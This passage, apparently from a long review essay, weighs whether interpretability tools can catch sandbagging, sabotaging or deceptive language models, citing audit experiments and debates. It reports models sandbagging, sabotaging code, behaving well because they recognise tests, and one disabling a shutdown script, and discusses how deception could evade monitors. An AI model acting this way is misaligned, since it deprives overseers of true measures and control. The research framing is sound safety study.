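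The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model and required no understanding of the model's internals. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. However, a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to restore than one with a password.

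After the game, the two teams worked together and tried sparse autoencoders, among other methods. These showed some promise, but the researchers already knew which models had the fault, and they found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won by using them.

### Catching saboteurs by reading transcripts

Carefully reading a model's outputs is sometimes enough to find a fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audits. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions that were not saboteurs. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all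 five models correctly without looking at any activations.

On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It usually flagged the conversations that contained evidence of sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it averaged scores and wrote a summary, partly because even the models that weren't sabotaging misbehaved fairly often. The person succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

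This is the developer's account of its own procedure, and the saboteurs were easy to catch. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to avoid detection, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The test therefore doesn't show that reading would catch a model that hides its aims. But since reading caught these overt saboteurs, catching one with interpretability tools would not, by itself, be much of an argument for the tools.

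### Explaining behaviour that arose by itself

All of these language models were deliberately trained to have faults, which may favour tools that read activations. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can search the activations just before its reply for a concept that nobody has mentioned. This has worked in practice, but many ordinary faults don't leave an unmentioned concept in the activations.

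*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake made by Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user shows the model a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min", which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, typically answering 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

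An automated system found thousands of such cases. It runs a model on many real conversations, looks for odd behaviour, and then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see what makes the behaviour stop. This gives a set of questions with known answers about whether an edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15 points. Renaming the inputs shifted the frequency by 83 points.

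The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of an edit from the transcript alone, or from the transcript plus one of three tools. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

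The tools changed some answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled. Their output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the predictor could mostly see these in the transcript anyway. The output hardly ever linked the two as cause and effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained such a link only 0.6% of the time.

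This is the strongest negative result so far, because the faults are natural and each answer comes from an experiment. Editing prompts is also cheaper, at one to two dollars for a full investigation. However, the test allowed only tools that read activations, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment itself. So the result doesn't cover attribution graphs, whose connections are claims about causes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require access to weights or circuits.

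People often defend the tools as a way to suggest explanations, which can then be tested in other ways. To examine this, the researchers went back to four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language. Claude Opus could come up with the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are not many, and a cause is easier to think of once somebody has found it, but published examples are presumably among the better examples of what the tools can do.

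### What developers report about new models

Developers also use interpretability on models they are about to release, and describe the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the company used the tools to check whether a model had recognised a test without saying so, and to look for unspoken reasoning about how an answer would be graded and negative emotions that the model didn't express.

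These are a developer's accounts of its own models, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. A person reading transcripts can't see a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model never writes it down. Editing the prompt can show that a model behaves differently when a situation looks less like a test, but it can't easily show that unspoken recognition of the test caused the difference. Interpretability tools might therefore add something these simpler methods can't, but the limits of those methods also make it hard to tell whether the tools have done so. Most of the examples in the system cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

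Karvonen and colleagues propose judging the tools first on questions of the same form whose answers can be checked, such as why Gemma misread randomNum. If a tool improved predictions there, we would have more reason to trust what it indicates about a model's unspoken suspicion. None of the three tools they tried has passed that test, although two of them, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, had helped expose planted behaviours in *AuditBench*.

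## Does the case hold for more capable and possibly deceptive models?

Hubinger's 2019 account of the plan to audit models and discard the bad ones assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. He had more ordinary faults in mind, such as a model that has learned to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. But developers most need the tools when a model is deceptive and behaves well because someone is examining it, since that is when they can learn least from its behaviour.

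Some invented numbers show how much depends on this limit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that an audit flags 90% of the deceptive models and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. Ten deceptive models and 855 honest ones pass. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. In general, if p is the share of deceptive models, d the share of them that the audit catches and f the share of honest models that it wrongly flags, then

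P(deceptive | clean) = p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ].

If more capable models could hide from the tools and detection dropped to 30%, then 70 deceptive models would pass along with the same 855 honest ones. A clean result would lower the chance that a model is deceptive only from 10% to about 7.6%. If detection dropped to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, a clean result would leave the chance at 10%.

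The developer of a single model sees the same clean result in all of these cases. Developers can measure detection on models with planted faults, but those models may be worse at hiding than the one they want to release. Tracking the number of alarms doesn't help much either, because a fall from 135 to 75 per 1,000 models could easily look like progress when just as many models would still be deceptive.

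### Olah's forecast

Olah expected models to become easier to read as they improved, at least for a while. Hubinger describes a curve that starts with very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few inputs, which are easy to read because each weight has an obvious meaning. Larger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that these models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones. More capable models can represent the proper concepts and so become clearer. His example was GoogLeNet, which is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

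In the comments on Hubinger's post, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, would fall on this curve. Olah could only speculate, but he expected it to use abstractions that human players lack and hoped that people could learn them with effort. Studying ImageNet networks had already taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. On this view, as models grow more capable, their concepts take longer to learn but don't suddenly become unreadable. Hubinger thought that readability might not decline at all if AI systems helped the person studying the model.

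A comparison of two image classifiers is weak evidence for a forecast about superhuman systems. Daniel Filan made a related objection in his review of the post. Better classifiers seem to use concepts closer to ours, but he didn't think anyone could be confident of this without knowing how the networks construct those concepts. He added that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People understand each other's concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain.

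Zimmermann and colleagues found lower readability scores for more accurate image networks. This counts against Olah's forecast, but the scores mainly concern single units, so Olah could still be right about features. If a better network packs more features into each unit, its features could become clearer while its units become more confusing. The predicted decline towards alien concepts is even harder to test, because a researcher would have to recognise a concept that people don't have.

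Language models have also become harder to study because they now take many steps to reach some decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) reports that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which a model may write a long chain of thought, use software tools and respond to what they return, choosing each word partly at random. An attribution graph explains one token, but explaining such a decision means following many passes through the network, which would be difficult even if the concepts were perfectly clear.

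### Can a deceptive model escape the tools?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) argues that auditing for deception is out of reach. Segerie objects to the approach of listing every feature in a model and looking for dangerous ones, because features aren't dangerous in themselves. If a channel's visualisation looks like a gun, the system may be dangerous, or it may just recognise guns. A deceptive plan could also combine parts that each look harmless.

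Segerie cites a scale on which Hubinger ranked interpretability methods by what they could achieve. Only the top two of its eight levels offer any defence against deception, and Segerie judged in 2023 that the field had reached the second-lowest level.

He also quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might do what its overseers want because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and consider other options only when it finds itself without an overseer.

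The model in the earlier example, which returns x − 2·max(0, x − 100), has a neuron that computes max(0, x − 100). That neuron outputs zero for every number up to 100, so an audit that reads activations only on those numbers will find nothing. This objection is therefore most serious for probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which all depend on the inputs that researchers try. It is less serious for a full account of the weights, which would include the neuron.

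In theory, a network could hide deception even from someone who reads every weight. A computer can check a password while storing only a scrambled version, from which nobody can recover the password. A network could recognise a secret trigger in the same way. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that undetectable deception is possible in principle, but replies that trained networks are a special class, because training finds algorithms that a network can learn from data. These are unlikely to be as hard to detect as the ones a cryptographer could design. That seems a good reply for a network straight out of training, but it is weaker for a model that can write its own encryption software and store its plans outside the network, where a tool that reads weights wouldn't find them.

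Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie's post, objects to its whole way of arguing. He says big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so one shouldn't dismiss a line of research because nobody can describe how it will be useful. Segerie wrote in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* that he had changed his mind a bit after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper by Bricken and colleagues on sparse autoencoders. Ngo's argument is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the results of today's audits more trustworthy.

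Segerie also makes a more practical claim, that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. One case from 2025 counts against this. As the DeepMind team recount, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. This was suspicious, and it turned out that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic used a steering vector to make it less aware of being in a test. One can make such a vector, v, by subtracting a layer's activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, for example one that describes real use and one that describes a test. While the model runs, its activations x become

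x′ = x − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. With the awareness of tests partly suppressed, Claude misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The tests had failed for much the same reason that tests of a deceptive model would, and access to the activations helped to repair them. However, the 8% may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because altering the activations can itself cause strange behaviour. The DeepMind team call this a core difficulty. They also report that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for. Recognising a test is also much simpler than concealing a long-term aim, so the same method may not work on a model that conceals one.

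### Showing that nothing was missed

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, used to believe that interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He accepts that faking thoughts seems much harder than faking answers, but he thinks people point out the deep flaws in behavioural tests while overlooking equally deep ones in interpretability. He doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough.

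His most important reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Finding a circuit for deception would be informative, but a researcher who finds none may have overlooked one. Most of a model's concepts may also still be undiscovered. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the roughly 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, would cover at most about 3% of that model's concepts.

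Researchers can partly measure how complete an explanation is. In causal scrubbing, they replace the activations that should not matter according to the explanation with activations from other inputs, and check how well the model still performs. They can express the result as the share of the lost performance that the explanation recovers:

share recovered = (L<sub>without</sub> − L<sub>explanation</sub>) / (L<sub>without</sub> − L<sub>model</sub>),

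where L is the model's average error. Suppose the error is 2.0 for the intact model, 7.0 when researchers scramble the part they want to explain, and 2.7 when they keep only what the explanation calls essential. The explanation then recovers 4.3 of the 5.0 points, or 86%. Segerie cites a real explanation of a two-layer language model that reached 86% after four rounds of refinement. He finds it worrying that such a small model was so difficult. The sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes the same complaint about the field in general, whose explanations account for little of how well models perform.

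An explanation could score almost perfectly and still miss a rare but important behaviour, because the score is an average. If a model deceives people on one input in 100,000, an explanation that leaves out the deception can agree with the model on 99.999% of inputs. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team in 2019, suggested a demanding standard, under which an explanation should be able to replace the network without affecting its final accuracy. An explanation that omits a rare behaviour could pass that test too. Both measures average over ordinary inputs, so they can miss rare behaviours just as behavioural tests can, which is the problem that looking inside the model was supposed to solve.

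One commenter on Nanda's post proposed a way to get around this: if people understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they set out to explain. Nanda objected that the "understood" part could still contain something hidden. For example, a feature labelled "dog" might have an activation of 3.1 in one case and 3.2 in another, and later layers could use the difference for something unrelated to dogs. He also thought there was probably a greater than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system people believed they understood.

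Another commenter argued that a complete list of features is unnecessary, because it would be enough to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. But a drop in alarms, like the one from 135 to 75 in the example above, could also occur because the models had become better at hiding deception, and researchers would have to rule that out first.

Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one imperfect safeguard among several. Its value then depends on whether it catches deceptive models that the other safeguards miss. Suppose a behavioural test catches half of the 100 deceptive models, also with 5% false alarms. Used alone, it passes 50 deceptive models and 855 honest ones, so about 5.5% of those that pass are deceptive. Developers then add the weakened audit that catches 30%. If the two methods fail independently, only 35 deceptive models and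 about 812 honest ones pass both, and the share falls to 4.1%. If the audit catches only deceptive models that the test also catches, 50 still pass, and the share rises to 5.8% because the audit removes only honest models from those that passed the test.

There is some reason to hope that the failures are at least partly independent. Another commenter points out that companies put a lot of effort into training a model's outputs to look friendly, and without similar pressure its activations may remain less misleading. That reason weakens if developers train on what the tools detect. Nanda also doesn't expect great accuracy from tools that take little compute, such as probes. He would be shocked if probes could detect things in unfamiliar situations with over 99% confidence on a new generation of models.

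### Are networks the wrong kind of thing to take apart?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards. A network is a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule of air. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a model of several terabytes has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If it did, they argue, people could probably have built a far smaller model that did the same job.

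A short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks arise. A rule that describes a model in nearly every situation could therefore be useless for an audit, even if it is useful for science. They add that the field has a poor record. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

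The essay's newsletter version exaggerates one piece of evidence. It reports that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, in March 2025. According to the version on the magazine's own site, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the researchers deprioritised only sparse autoencoders, which matches the team's later account.

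Olah would answer that an explanation doesn't need to be short. He compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code, and accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he suggests that the problem may be "merely very hard but not impossible". A programmer can fix one part of the kernel without memorising the rest, so perhaps an auditor could read only the parts of the explanation that are relevant to a question. But to be sure of the answer, the auditor would also have to check that no other part of the network changes it, which again requires a complete explanation of the network.

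Hendrycks and Hiscott still see a place for looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The steering vector used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to such a pattern than to a circuit, so its success supports their alternative as much as it supports interpretability. Nanda's doubts apply to their alternative too, because a pattern that distinguishes familiar lies from familiar truths may miss a new kind of lie.

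### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers who still want to look inside models now disagree about what to aim for. Until about 2024, much of the field hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. The DeepMind team have given this up as their main goal and judge methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks. Gao (2025) defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

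| | Pragmatic strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Solve particular safety problems with whatever method works | Fully understand how networks work |
| Measure of progress | Success on a task, compared with simpler methods | Explanations that are simple and that preserve the model's performance when researchers replace everything else |
| What researchers study | Mostly recent, capable models | Often small models, some of them designed to be readable |
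| Main risk | A method may stop working on future models without anyone knowing why | Full understanding may come too late or prove impossible |

The pragmatic strategy starts from a problem that people will need to solve in future models, such as finding hidden goals. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" that they can test now, such as finding a goal that colleagues have planted, and try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought, without needing to read its activations, and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions, because it had also been told to finish a set of maths problems. Once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, Gemini always complied.

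The team's experience with sparse autoencoders led them to this approach. They spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also uses the Claude case to argue for simple methods, since the steering vector there worked better than more complex methods.

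Gao worries about fixes that work for unknown reasons. He compares them to changing vaguely relevant settings until a broken program runs again, without being able to predict when it will next break. He wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which will probably differ a lot from current ones. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress on the ambitious strategy. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit included more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

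The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao admits, because his team trained new models to be easy to read, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. He also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He sees this as room for progress, but it also shows how far away the goal is. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead.

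Each strategy can also create bad incentives. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. A rule that every project must soon improve performance on a measurable task might have excluded their work. The DeepMind team, however, warn that curiosity can keep researchers busy for months on questions that lead nowhere. They call full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't want it to stop, but they think most additional researchers would achieve more on safety tasks.

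The disagreement continued into 2026. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an undated reply to the DeepMind team, objects that interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model at all, so methods survive because they improve a score, whether or not they produce understanding. Research on the ambitious strategy has continued, though full explanations are still scarce even for tiny networks. A January 2026 post that links to Gao's essay is titled *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, and even GoogLeNet has thousands of times that many.

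One of the DeepMind team's examples of a proxy task was predicting which changes to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour. None of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried in 2026 helped with this. Gao could reply that, without real understanding, we should expect tools to fail in this way. But his strategy has no comparable result on a large model.

### The goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a more ambitious bet that within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they do, interpretability may not be that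 reliable until years later. One way he proposed to gain time was to restrict chip exports to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

As of October 2026, the public evidence doesn't suggest that the 2027 goal is close. In *AuditBench*, the auditor succeeded less than half the time even on the group of models where interpretability tools helped most. The goal is also hard to check, because Amodei's essay doesn't define "reliably" or list the problems that count.

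Reaching the goal wouldn't necessarily help with deception either. Suppose that, of 100 faulty models, 90 have ordinary faults and 10 are deceptive, and that the tools catch 90% of the ordinary faults but only 30% of the deceptive models. They would detect 84 of the 100 problems, which is most of them, but miss seven of the ten deceptive models.
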